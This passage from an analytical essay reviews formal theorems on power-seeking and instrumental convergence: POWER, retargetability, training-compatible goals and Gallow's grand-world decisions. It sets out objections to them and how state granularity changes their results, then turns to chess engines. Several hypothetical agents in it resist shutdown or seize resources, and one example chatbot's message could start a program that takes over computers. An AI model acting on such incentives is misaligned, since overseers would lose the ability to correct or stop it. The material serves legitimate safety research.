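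Nothing in H resists the agent. A region changes only in response to the agent's actions, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the model can include other agents only if the first agent can somehow predict the results of its actions. Suppose that whenever the agent burned a bit in H, the inhabitants destroyed a bit in A. The best score would then be 1 again, and burning H would be pointless. Likewise, the agent in the model trades with others for as long as it gains more that way than by taking their resources.

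Finally, the agent knows every feasible strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this makes the agent "more or less omniscient" and that their model can't show when a system with limited computing power would begin to seek resources. They are confident only that a sufficiently powerful system would very likely strip a region of its resources if it could figure out how. An agent that didn't know it could burn bits in H would leave them alone, like the planner with no representation of a second server.

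Another limit they mention is that the agent stands outside its environment. None of the regions contains the agent, so nothing that happens in them can damage it or switch it off. They suggest giving some region a state that removes all the agent's effective actions, but consider this rather ad hoc.

Suppose a third region of the Bit Universe contains a timer that disables the agent after two steps, and one action there stops the timer. The agent stops it, because two more steps raise the score from 1 to 3. If "burn in H" is missing, the agent scores 1 whether or not the timer runs, so it has no reason to interfere. In this case, resistance to shutdown depends on what the agent could do with the extra time. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that powerful systems will probably have incentives to preserve themselves as well as to gather resources, but their three theorems are only about resources.

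The paper ends with the question of what the field should try to build. It could build autonomous agents that maximize a goal, or tools with "such limited autonomy and domain of action" that nobody has to worry about dangerous subgoals. MIRI's announcement likewise suggests building capable agents that violate the model's assumptions, so that they avoid dangerous behavior even without the right goals. The agent that can't burn bits in H is a small example of a limited tool, and it leaves two of the three bits in A unfilled.

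## Theorems that count the options left open

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give their agent one goal and work out which resources it will take. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) instead fix the environment and vary the goal. They ask how many goals would lead an optimal agent to avoid shutdown or keep its options open. Their environment is a Markov decision process without rewards, and a goal is any assignment of rewards to its states.

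### Visit distributions and POWER

Turner and colleagues describe a policy by its *visit distribution*, which lists the expected number of visits the agent will make to each state under that policy. A visit *t* steps from now counts as γ^t of a visit. If γ = 0.9 and the agent never leaves its current state, that state gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 visits and every other state gets none. The policy's value is the sum of each state's visits times its reward. As far as reward is concerned, then, the agent's options in a state are just the visit distributions available from it. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave allows only one visit distribution.

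The *POWER* of a state, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is roughly how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s, and E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and its choices can't affect that reward. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

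Suppose an agent can either enter a shutdown state or go to a lobby that leads to three rooms, A, B and C, and it can stay forever in whichever room it enters. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The shutdown state has a POWER of 0.5, the average of one such number. From the lobby the agent goes to the room with the highest reward, so the lobby has a POWER of 0.75, the average of the highest of three such numbers. In general, a state from which the agent can reach *n* end states has a POWER of *n*/(*n* + 1), the average of the highest of *n* such numbers. If the end states are several steps away, the formula holds only for γ close to 1, when the rewards along the way hardly count.

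Other assumptions about rewards give very different figures. In the last column below, one randomly chosen end state out of 2,000 has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0.

| End states within reach | POWER with uniform rewards | POWER with one valuable end state in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shutdown) | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.0015 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.999001 | 0.5 |
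| 1,001 | 0.999002 | 0.5005 |

With uniform rewards, going from one end state to three adds 0.25 to POWER, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 adds about a millionth. With one valuable end state, each addition raises POWER by the same 0.0005. More options mean more POWER in both columns, but the size of the increase depends entirely on the assumed rewards, and nobody knows which assumption fits future AI systems.

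### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues count rearrangements of reward functions so that they don't have to choose a distribution over them. They call the set of all reward functions made by rearranging one function's values among the states its *orbit*. A comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it as satisfy its opposite.

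For example, suppose the four end states have rewards of 9, 5, 2 and 0 in some order. Shutdown has the 9 in six of the 24 possible orders, and a patient agent goes to the lobby in the other 18. Any four different numbers give the same three-to-one ratio.

The first main result is that one state has at least as much POWER as another, for most reward functions and at any discount rate, if its options include a copy of the other's. One set of options includes a copy of a second if swapping the labels of some states turns the second set into part of the first. Similarly, if two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the options after the first include a copy of those after the second, the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second.

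The proof shows that if a reward function makes the smaller set of options better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the larger set better. Different functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour the smaller set can never be in the majority.

The other main result concerns agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future (γ = 1). That average depends only on the agent's destination, meaning the state or cycle of states in which it eventually stays. If one set of destinations contains a copy of another, and the two sets are suitably separate, the larger set contains an optimal destination for at least as many reward functions as the smaller one. Turner and colleagues note that few environments have the symmetries their first result needs, while this one applies to many.

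A corollary covers shutdown. If an agent could remain forever in any of several states, then for most reward functions it will not end up in any particular one of them. A robot can still pause in the middle of a room, because it can leave again. But an agent can't leave a shutdown state, so for most reward functions it has to avoid entering one. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but replacing its scoring with arbitrary rewards. Most of these rewards make it optimal to avoid the nearby ghost, because a player who stays alive can reach thousands of final screens instead of the single one that follows death.

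Moving to the state with more POWER is also not always optimal. In one small environment with uniformly distributed rewards, an agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3. Moving to the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. It leads to every destination the second does, but for most goals the route through it is longer.

The counts also leave out any penalty that applies only to resisting shutdown. With uniformly distributed rewards, three quarters of goals favour the lobby. A penalty of 0.25 for every step the agent stays on would cut that share to almost exactly half, and a penalty of 0.5 would cut it to about 27 percent. Swapping rewards then no longer shows which option most goals favour, because the penalty does not move with the rewards. A one-time penalty, however, makes no difference to an agent that maximizes its average reward over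 an unlimited future.

### A goal about one state

The theorems apply to narrow goals as well as to broad ones, such as a reward function with a different value for every state. They hold within every orbit, including that of a goal that gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else. In the example there are four such goals, one for each end state. Three lead the agent to the lobby and one leads it to shut down. Narrowing the goal to a single state therefore doesn't change the ratio, while removing actions does. If the agent can't enter rooms B and C, only the goal about A favours the lobby, one goal still favours shutdown, and the other two leave the agent indifferent. This gives some support to the means hypothesis.

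However, an agent whose only goal is to be in room A doesn't care about options for their own sake. It would lose nothing if someone locked B and C, and it would give up both for a quicker way into A. The tendency to keep options open is a property of the collection of goals as a whole. When we know an agent's narrow goal, we can check whether shutdown would keep it from the one state it wants, and the number of other states it could reach is irrelevant.

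The goal of being in room A is also broader than it looks, because the agent receives a reward for every step it spends there, forever. Suppose instead that an agent receives a reward of 1 only in the step when it delivers a report. At γ = 0.9, it has a reason to avoid shutdown only until it delivers the report. But a single reward averaged over an unlimited future is zero, so an agent that maximizes average reward is indifferent to shutdown even before delivery. The shutdown corollary thus depends on goals that keep producing reward. This favours the ends hypothesis with respect to duration, although an agent with an ordinary discount rate may still resist shutdown for the length of a short task.

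The definition of POWER also assumes that the agent can find an optimal policy for any goal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues drop this assumption and count only the best policy the agent knows about. Their example has two branches. The first leads to two end states that are easy to find. The second leads to one that is easy to find and two that the agent can reach only by choosing a particular action from an astronomically long list. With uniform rewards and full knowledge, the first branch has a POWER of 2/3 and the second has 3/4. An agent that knows only the three easy end states still gets 2/3 from the first branch but only 1/2 from the second, so the first gives it more power in the revised sense.

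### Decision-makers that are not optimal

Trained systems are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that a system can tend to seek power without being optimal. They consider any procedure that makes a choice based on a parameter, such as a utility function. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the parameter turns every choice of the first set into a choice of the second.

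Their Pac-Man example has three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. If death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a maximizer chooses death. Swapping death's utility with either fruit's makes it choose that fruit. According to their main theorem, if *n* rearrangements shift the choice from one set of outcomes to a second set, and always produce distinct parameters, at least *n* times as many members of each orbit favour the second set as favour the first. Here *n* is 2, and the orbit is the six ways of assigning the three utilities, four of which lead to fruit.

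A procedure can be retargetable without maximizing anything. In one of the paper's examples, a procedure takes a number from one to six and chooses death only if the number is one. A procedure that chooses death for every parameter value is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The result depends on what the parameter assigns values to. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose only climbing down avoids death. If the parameter gives a value to each *move*, most parameters lead the agent to die, because four of the five moves are fatal. If it gives a value to each final *outcome*, most parameters lead the agent to survive, because survival makes many more outcomes possible. The prediction of survival therefore applies only to systems that choose moves for their later results.

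Turner and Tadepalli also use the game to examine what training can produce. They imagine rewarding an agent at the end of an episode for each item it holds, with one value for a key and another for a sword. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to find its way out of the first room, so no choice of values would make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms may take the key and stay in the first room if the key is worth more, but swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. The two algorithms face the same game and the same range of possible goals, and differ only in their ability to find options.

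They speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because people want algorithms they can train for many tasks. In 2022, they thought current agents were safe to train only because these agents couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. This is close to the means hypothesis, since the agents lacked the ability to find a way of resisting rather than a broader goal. But the theorem compares the results of many training runs with different rewards, so it doesn't establish that a particular agent with a narrow goal would begin to resist shutdown if it became better at exploring.

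### Goals that training leaves open

Developers choose rewards to get the behavior they want, so freely rearranged rewards may poorly represent the goals that real agents will have. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, restrict the count to a *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behavior in training would have been optimal. Their example is the game CoinRun, where the coin is always at the end of the level during training. An agent whose goal is to get the coin and one whose goal is to reach the end behave identically until somebody moves the coin.

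If the agent never visited a state in training, the training data don't limit how much it values that state. Rearranging the values of unvisited states therefore produces other goals that fit the training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. If it can reach *n* states that it could then revisit often enough, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead it to avoid shutdown. With three such states, the share is at least 75 percent. The same expression gives POWER with uniform rewards, but here it is a share of goals.

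In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so a state it can revisit has an advantage. Such a state counts toward *n* if its discounted number of visits is greater than one. At γ = 0.9, a state where the agent can remain counts if it is at most 22 steps away. At γ = 0.5, it counts only if it is one step away. A less patient agent thus has fewer such states within reach, and the guaranteed share of goals that avoid shutdown may be smaller. The result also depends on how long a period the goal covers, even when the agent's actions stay the same.

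The result requires several strong assumptions, most of which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must learn a goal, and training must select that goal at random from the compatible set. All rewards must be zero or positive, and the agent must be patient. It must also be unable to get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training. Random selection is probably the hardest assumption to accept, because training methods favour some solutions over others even when both fit the data. The proof also assumes that the agent never experienced shutdown in training. Developers could include shutdowns in training, and the theorem would then no longer apply as it stands, though the agent might still treat an unfamiliar kind of shutdown differently.

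### Rearranged goals and actual agents

Thorstad objects that the theorems support a different premise from the one the argument for catastrophe needs, a problem he calls *premise shifting*. Turner and colleagues prove that agents tend to preserve options and avoid shutdown, then conjecture that they will accumulate resources at other agents' expense. But an agent could try to keep its options open without disempowering anyone, and POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, which might be benign ones such as saving the whales.

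Turner and colleagues concede much of this, writing that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Tarsney gives an example in which it doesn't. In a group of very deferential friends ordering a pizza, each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer.

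Premise shifting is a serious problem for an argument whose conclusion is catastrophe, but less of a problem for comparing ends with means, because avoiding shutdown is already an instrumental subgoal, whether or not it leads to anything worse.

Thorstad has another objection that does affect the comparison. Agents act on the values they have, and we may learn little about them from what they would do with rearranged values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if these values were swapped, but it isn't plausible that they could easily have been. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more arrangements that favour crime but hardly affects the chance that he will commit a crime. Likewise, an agent that values shutdown most will shut down, however many rearrangements of its values would make it resist. He also argues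 that one could reverse the count by replacing the shutdown state with a large enough network of harmless states.

One could reply that the theorems are meant for cases where we don't know the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In a 2024 version of his argument, Thorstad answers that they have to argue for this difficulty, and that a theorem that leaves out the designers' choices can't establish it. Krakovna and Kramar give a better reply because they rearrange only the values that training left open, but they still have to assume that every goal compatible with training is equally likely.

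Thorstad's objection seems right about any agent whose goal we know. For the report-writing agent, we can ask directly whether staying on or acquiring a server would help with the report, so we don't need to count other goals. The theorems are more useful for a system whose goal we're unsure of, but only if we have some reason to think rearranged goals are about equally likely.

### Options that power cannot rank

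Tarsney asks how far one can predict an agent's choices from power alone, without knowing its goals. He describes each option as a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, and also lets the agent shift the probabilities a little further in any direction, then every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer the first. Such cases are rare, because most real choices involve tradeoffs.

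He proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose. His counterexample has four outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. In another, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Raises one outcome to 1/2 |
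|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers the power to rule something out, and the other agent prefers the power to promote something. If the utilities are instead drawn independently from a uniform distribution, both situations are worth 0.6 on average, so an average like POWER would rank them equally.

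A narrow goal can be of either kind, so knowing that a goal is narrow doesn't settle which kind of power the agent would seek. Nearly every likely outcome satisfies the goal of finishing a routine report, so an agent with that goal mainly needs protection from the few outcomes in which something stops it. Only the rare outcomes that include a proof satisfy the Riemann machine's goal, so it has more use for whatever makes those outcomes more likely.

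Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent can do no better than getting its favourite outcome for certain, so absolute power is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the agent's goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Even an agent with a realistic chance of getting such power may decline if its prospects are already very good or if the attempt would set back its goal. The coffee robot already has a 99 percent chance of success, so controlling everything could add at most one percentage point.

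### Applying the theorems to trained systems

Turner has expressed doubts about using these results to predict what trained systems will do. A footnote in Turner and Tadepalli cites an argument he made elsewhere in 2022 that trained systems do not necessarily optimize reward. Reward changes the network during training and so affects how it behaves in new situations, but nothing guarantees that the finished system will seek more reward. An optimal policy for some reward function may therefore be a poor guide to a system trained with that function. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about the costs of human override, treats this as a general caution that also applies to the later theorems.

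The retargetability result is less exposed to this problem than the original one because it doesn't require the system to pursue its reward. It would be enough if training with different rewards produced systems with different goals of their own. Turner and Tadepalli suspect this will happen with advanced systems but call this speculation. Krakovna and Kramar also allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward, but they still assume that the agent has a goal.

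In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner also cited the power-seeking results as a reason to doubt that developers should think of an aligned AI system as a maximizer of some objective. If he is right, developers may be able to avoid the incentives the theorems describe by building systems that choose in some other way, even when those systems have many options.

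## How the division into states and actions changes the theorems

The theorems in the previous section count the goals that favour one action over another, and the count depends on how many states the model contains. A modeller has to decide which differences between situations make them separate states, which movements count as separate actions and how long one step lasts. A model's *granularity* is how fine these divisions are. If modellers could choose any granularity, they could make most goals favour shutdown or most goals oppose it.

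### One end state or a million

In *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Turner uses a diagram in which an agent can go down, which leads to one end state, or right, which leads to three. As in the choice between shutdown and the lobby with three rooms, going right is optimal with probability 3/4 if the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution and the discount rate is close to 1.

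Redrawing the diagram with *m* variants of the lower end state, each with its own independent reward, would make going down optimal with probability *m*/(*m* + 3).

| Variants of the lower end state | Going down is optimal | Going right is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 75% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9997% | 0.0003% |

The agent can make the same movements in every row. The theorems of Turner and colleagues also hold in every row, but they imply a tendency to go right when there is one variant and down when there are nine.

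If going down means shutting down, the variants might be different patterns of dust on the machine afterward. A goal that ignores dust gives every pattern the same reward, so dividing the state makes no difference to it. The report-writing agent has such a goal. If someone switches it off too early, there is no report and the outcome is worth 0, whatever the dust looks like. The figures in the table change only because the rewards for two patterns of dust can differ as much as the rewards for two unrelated outcomes.

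### States that record the past

Turner was answering several people, including a forum user called ofer. Ofer imagined a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeler includes the blog in the state, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. The diagram becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and if rewards are independent, every state has the same POWER.

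Turner has worked out a similar case himself. An agent sees an image of four black or white pixels and changes one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it changes the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect. The table compares dying with changing the second pixel first, for three kinds of goal.

| What the goal can value | Futures after dying | Futures after changing the second pixel | Goals that favour the second pixel |
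|---|---|---|---|
| The final image | 1 | 8 | At least 8 in 9 |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | About 3 × 10²⁹ | Nearly all |
| The whole sequence of images and actions | About 3 × 10²⁹ | About 3 × 10²⁹ | Half |

(Turner counts 16 final images, but an agent that has to change exactly one pixel per step can reach only half of them by the last step.)

The agent's actions and their effects are the same in all three rows, and only the range of possible goals differs. Turner writes that when goals can also depend on the actions themselves, optimal behavior tends to look like "random twitching". A free choice of means therefore produces convergence only if the goals are mainly about results.

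Turner answered ofer by pointing out that most goals people would give a machine are about results. Goals that made sense before the blog was added don't depend on it, so they favour the same actions as before. The tendency disappears only if we draw new goals at random and let them depend on the blog as much as on everything else. In 2023 Turner added a note calling the pixel result correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, in line with his other doubts about treating rewards as goals.

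The even split in the last row also depends on the odd assumption that the record keeps listing the actions an agent chooses after it dies, although they no longer do anything. Turner pointed out that a security camera wouldn't do this, because a destroyed agent can't influence what the camera films. If the record stopped at death, dying would again leave one future. ofer replied that the agent might stay alive with its robot arms sealed in a small box, where it could still move them without affecting anything outside. That would preserve the even split, but only across goals that value movements in the box as highly as changes in the rest of the world.

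### Turner's reply

Turner once accepted that the theorems depend on subjective modeling decisions, but he now thinks this is wrong. To train a system, its developers have to specify what it observes and what it can output. In Pac-Man, the observations might be game screens and the outputs might be numbers sent to the game's code. If the next screen depends only on the current screen and the latest action, these two encodings and the rules of the game fix the whole model. (Turner leaves out hardware failures and other physical events outside the game.)

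Turner treats the number of states as a fact about the encoding that anyone can check, and rejects as false the claim that being eaten by the red ghost is really "5 googolplex" different states. If that claim were true, and rewards could distinguish all those states, optimal policies would tend to let the ghost eat them. We may not know how a future system will encode its observations, but that doesn't justify assuming any number of states we like.

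A commenter objected that this only moves the subjective choice to the interface. Designers could describe Pac-Man with three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Surviving would then leave no more options open than dying. The commenter also thought that reasonable encodings may not differ much, because designers want enough detail for good performance but not so much that the model becomes unusable. Turner replied that which architecture developers use is an empirical question. This seems right, because although developers choose the encoding, it is then as much a fact about the system as its size.

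However, the reply has an awkward consequence for systems whose state is a text. An example from ofer is a chatbot that works as a salesperson. If the state is everything the customer and the chatbot have written, each possible message leads to a different text. If nothing can stop the chatbot from writing more, the diagram is again a regular tree. Turner agreed that most goals would then favour no particular message.

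ofer then asked about one particular goal, the amount of money the customer pays, and let the state include the position of every atom on Earth. Suppose some message would cause the customer to start a program that takes over most of the world's computers and sends the payments. An optimal policy for this goal would send that message or another that earns at least as much. Turner objected that instrumental convergence is about most goals and that one goal proves nothing about most. He is right about the definition, but a company that deploys a chatbot gives it a particular goal, and an even split across all possible goals is no evidence that this one is safe.

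### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the splitting of states to pose a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. He replaces the shutdown state in one of their examples with Dreamland, a network of states that each stand for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its options include a copy of the options in either of the two rooms the agent could enter instead. The theorems then imply that most goals favour Dreamland.

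Turner and colleagues could accept this result, but Thorstad argues that developers could then remove the threat by teaching their systems about Dreamland. Turner and colleagues could instead answer that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he thinks it gives up the method of counting. If an agent treats a huge network of states much as it would treat a single shutdown state, we can't conclude much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

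Teaching systems about Dreamland wouldn't be a good safeguard. The coffee robot gains nothing from entering Dreamland, however many dream states there are, because none of them contains a delivered coffee. But the number of states is also irrelevant to the robot when an ordinary off switch leads to only one, which counts against the original argument.

There is a stronger case for valuing the dream states similarly. Suppose they all share one reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each adds its own bonus of at most 0.01. The alternative is the branch with three end states in Turner's diagram, with independent uniform rewards. Even an enormous Dreamland is then optimal for only about 26 percent of goals, compared with 25 percent for a single state without a bonus. If the bonuses can be as large as 0.5, the share is about 73 percent. So one can reject the extreme result without claiming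 that the number of options never matters, but this requires evidence about how differently real goals value the options, which the theorems don't provide.

Turner's reply works well for a system with a fixed encoding, since one can check whether it has one dream state or a million. It is less useful for a system that learns its own representation. Hutter (2008), in *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, described extracting states from raw observations as an art performed by human designers, and proposed a criterion that would let an agent search for suitable states itself. An agent that is part of the world must merge some states because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, its models have to fit inside the world they describe. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) treats the events that an agent can distinguish as a smaller collection than those an outside observer can. Under certain mathematical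 conditions, one can simplify the world's dynamics to match the smaller collection without changing the agent's internal process.

Which states a learning system merges probably depends on its training. If training rewards reconstructing images accurately, the system would tend to keep two dream states apart when they look different. If training rewards only predicting reward, it would tend to merge them. *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?* adds that there may be no finite set of learned states that preserves the environment's exact dynamics, in which case theorems about finite models apply only approximately.

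Researchers can recover some of this from behavior. According to *General agents need world models*, the policy of any agent that does well enough on a large set of simple goals contains an approximate model of how its environment changes. But the proof assumes that the states are given and fully observed, so we can't use it to determine which states a system would construct for itself. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) notes that some tasks don't require a full model of the world, so the behavior of an agent with a narrow goal may reveal less.

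Turner can still reply that a learned representation is a fact about the system. But developers can discover this fact only after training, and it may change as training continues. The encoding also doesn't determine how the system's goals value its states. His reply therefore answers the charge that granularity is arbitrary, but it doesn't fully answer Thorstad.

### Copied actions and shorter steps

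A model can also divide actions more finely. Suppose the report-writing agent can type the command "write" in 99 ways, all with the same effect. An agent that finds the best plan isn't affected, because the copies don't lead to any new states.

Copies of an action do matter to a planner that tries a limited number of random plans and picks the best. In the four-state model at γ = 0.9, the best plan is to acquire the server first. If the only commands are "write" and "acquire", a planner that samples ten first actions at random includes "acquire" with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 percent. With 99 versions of "write" and one "acquire", the probability falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. The goal and the possible results are the same, but the agent now usually writes on the ordinary computer. Turner and Tadepalli's results extend to random and learned decision-makers, so the number of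 copies can matter for some of the systems they cover. Few real planners sample every command equally often, but any planner that samples may miss an option it rarely draws.

Changing the length of a time step has a different effect, because with γ fixed it changes how far ahead in time the agent looks. At γ = 0.99, the weights of all future steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the agent in effect looks about 100 steps ahead. This is less than two minutes if a step is a second, and just over four days if a step is an hour.

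In the four-state model, suppose getting the server delays the report by *k* steps. Getting it is then worth 0.9 × 0.99^*k*, compared with 0.6 for writing at once, so getting it is better if the delay is at most 40 steps. An agent with one-hour steps would spend a day and a half getting the server, while an agent with one-second steps wouldn't get it if that took a minute. By shortening the step and keeping the discount rate at 0.99, the modeler changes the goal as well as the units. The goal now covers a much shorter time, so the agent's ends are less broad. To leave the goal unchanged, the modeler would have to raise the discount rate to about 0.999997 per second.

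Even with that correction, shorter steps can give the agent more means. If a person walks toward its off switch, an agent that acts every second may be able to lock the door, while one that acts once an hour can't react in time.

### Complete plans and first steps

Gallow's distinction between *small-world* and *grand-world* decisions closely resembles the one between leaving out the blog and including it. His "worlds" are descriptions of how things might turn out. Two different acts might lead to the same world in a small-world decision, but never in a grand-world decision, because there each world includes at least the act that the agent chose.

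Suppose that for every outcome there is an act certain to produce it, and that one other act has an uncertain outcome. In the small-world version, no set of desires makes the uncertain act better than all the others, since the agent can choose the act that guarantees its favourite outcome. In the grand-world version, the agent might prefer the uncertain act because it likes not knowing what will happen. Gallow thinks grand-world decisions are the right ones to study, because real agents may care how they spend their time. For example, a machine that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to take people's atoms.

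He then assumes that the desires of Sia, his superintelligent agent, are random in the sense that we expect every world to satisfy them equally well, our uncertainty is symmetric around that expected value, and we learn nothing about how much she values one world from how much she values another. Proposition 3 then states that for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This also holds in small-world decisions.

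Proposition 4 is about which act is best overall, and it also assumes that Sia's desires follow the same normal distribution for every world. In a grand-world decision, an act is then more likely to be best if it leaves less to chance, because averaging over several possible worlds makes very high or very low values less likely. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probabilities of its possible worlds, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act with one certain result scores 1, a coin toss scores 0.71 and an even draw among four worlds scores 0.5. Among these three acts, the certain one has about a 38 percent chance of being best, the coin toss 33 percent and the draw 29 percent.

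According to Proposition 5, Sia chooses each of the *n* acts in a grand-world decision with a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1). That minimum is 25 percent with three acts and 12.5 percent with four. With 100 acts it is practically zero, so we can infer little from the proposition about an agent with as many options as a command line provides.

A commenter on Gallow's draft doubted the assumption that Sia's desires about different worlds are independent, since we should expect similar worlds to have similar value. The patterns of dust raise the same problem. The independence assumption is least plausible when a model divides outcomes most finely.

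Including the act in the outcome doesn't remove every convergent tendency, though. Gallow considers a choice between keeping one's desires and changing them. If Sia keeps hers, she can go on to choose *a* or *b*. If she changes them, her new desires will make her choose *a*. Even if she cares whether her desires change, she compares one available world (change and get *a*) with the better of two (keep and get *a*, or keep and get *b*). If the values of these three worlds are independent and identically distributed, she prefers to keep her desires in two thirds of cases. This is because changing them takes away a choice, much as death does if the record of actions ends at death.

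Gallow extends his results to sequences of decisions by treating a complete plan as a single act. One of his examples supports the reply about the 1,000-number world, that two plans can be equally likely even though most plans share a first step. Each day, Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes, she has ten plans and is equally likely to prefer either of any two. But nine of the ten begin with waiting, so she has a 90 percent chance of waiting on the first day. Gallow accepts this, and his findings include a bias toward choices that allow more choices later.

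He denies that it amounts to a bias toward survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Many plans begin with roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so with random desires she is much more likely to play. But this result depends on treating Sia's whole life after the safe option as one outcome while listing each further round of roulette separately. If the model also included her choices after she stops playing, many plans would begin with the safe option too.

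## Chess engines and other optimizers with fixed moves

A chess engine's code fixes its states and actions, so there is no need to argue about what they are. Engines are also extremely strong optimizers, so they show what a powerful search does when it can choose only from a fixed list of moves. Two of the best known are Stockfish, an open-source program that volunteers have developed since 2008, and AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017.

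### How an engine chooses a move

Stockfish builds a tree of possible continuations by listing the legal moves in the current position, then the legal replies to each, and so on. It can rarely follow these to the end of the game, so at some depth it stops and gives each position it has reached a number, called an *evaluation*, which is higher the better the position is for Stockfish. It then works back up the tree, taking the highest number on Stockfish's turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

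Suppose Stockfish can play A or B. The opponent's replies to B lead to positions worth 0.2 and 0.3 to Stockfish, so B is worth 0.2, because the opponent will choose the lower value. If the first reply to A leads to a position worth −1, then A is worth at most −1, and Stockfish can reject it without looking at the other replies. This shortcut is called *alpha-beta pruning*, and it saves a lot of computation without changing the result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that Stockfish 8 searched about 70 million positions per second.

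The evaluation in that version was a weighted sum of features that programmers wrote by hand, such as the value of the pieces, how freely they could move and how safe the king was. In 2024, the Stockfish developers removed the handwritten evaluation, and neural networks now do all the evaluation. The tree search still uses the scores in much the same way.

AlphaZero has a neural network that takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its search simulates many short continuations. In each position, it favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions and have been tried few times. It then plays the move it has tried most often. AlphaZero averages over the positions it has examined, whereas Stockfish assumes the opponent will make the best reply. AlphaZero searched only about 80,000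 positions per second, but it won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish 8 and drew the other 72.

Stockfish has become much stronger since then. Computer Chess Index (2026), an independent rating site, rates version 18 (January 2026) 424 points above version 10 (November 2018) at the shortest of its three time limits. On the usual Elo scale, version 18 should therefore score about 92 percent against version 10, with a draw counting as half a win. The Stockfish developers report that version 19 gains up to 44 more points. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, ranks version 18 first among engines in one chess variant and second in another. These ratings only compare engines with each other, but TIME describes Stockfish as a much better player than any human.

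In all this time, Stockfish's search has looked only at chess moves. A stronger version finds better ones, but nothing of a different kind.

### What the search leaves out

AlphaZero's network receives 119 grids of 64 squares. They show the current and recent positions of the pieces, any repeated positions, whose turn it is, the number of moves played, and a few facts that matter for castling and draws. The network outputs a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. None of these inputs or outputs represents the computer that runs AlphaZero or the switch that would turn it off.

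AlphaZero models its opponent only as a source of chess moves, so the modeled opponent can't get tired, take a bribe or turn AlphaZero off. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that AlphaZero can model the opponent by using its own policy with the roles reversed.

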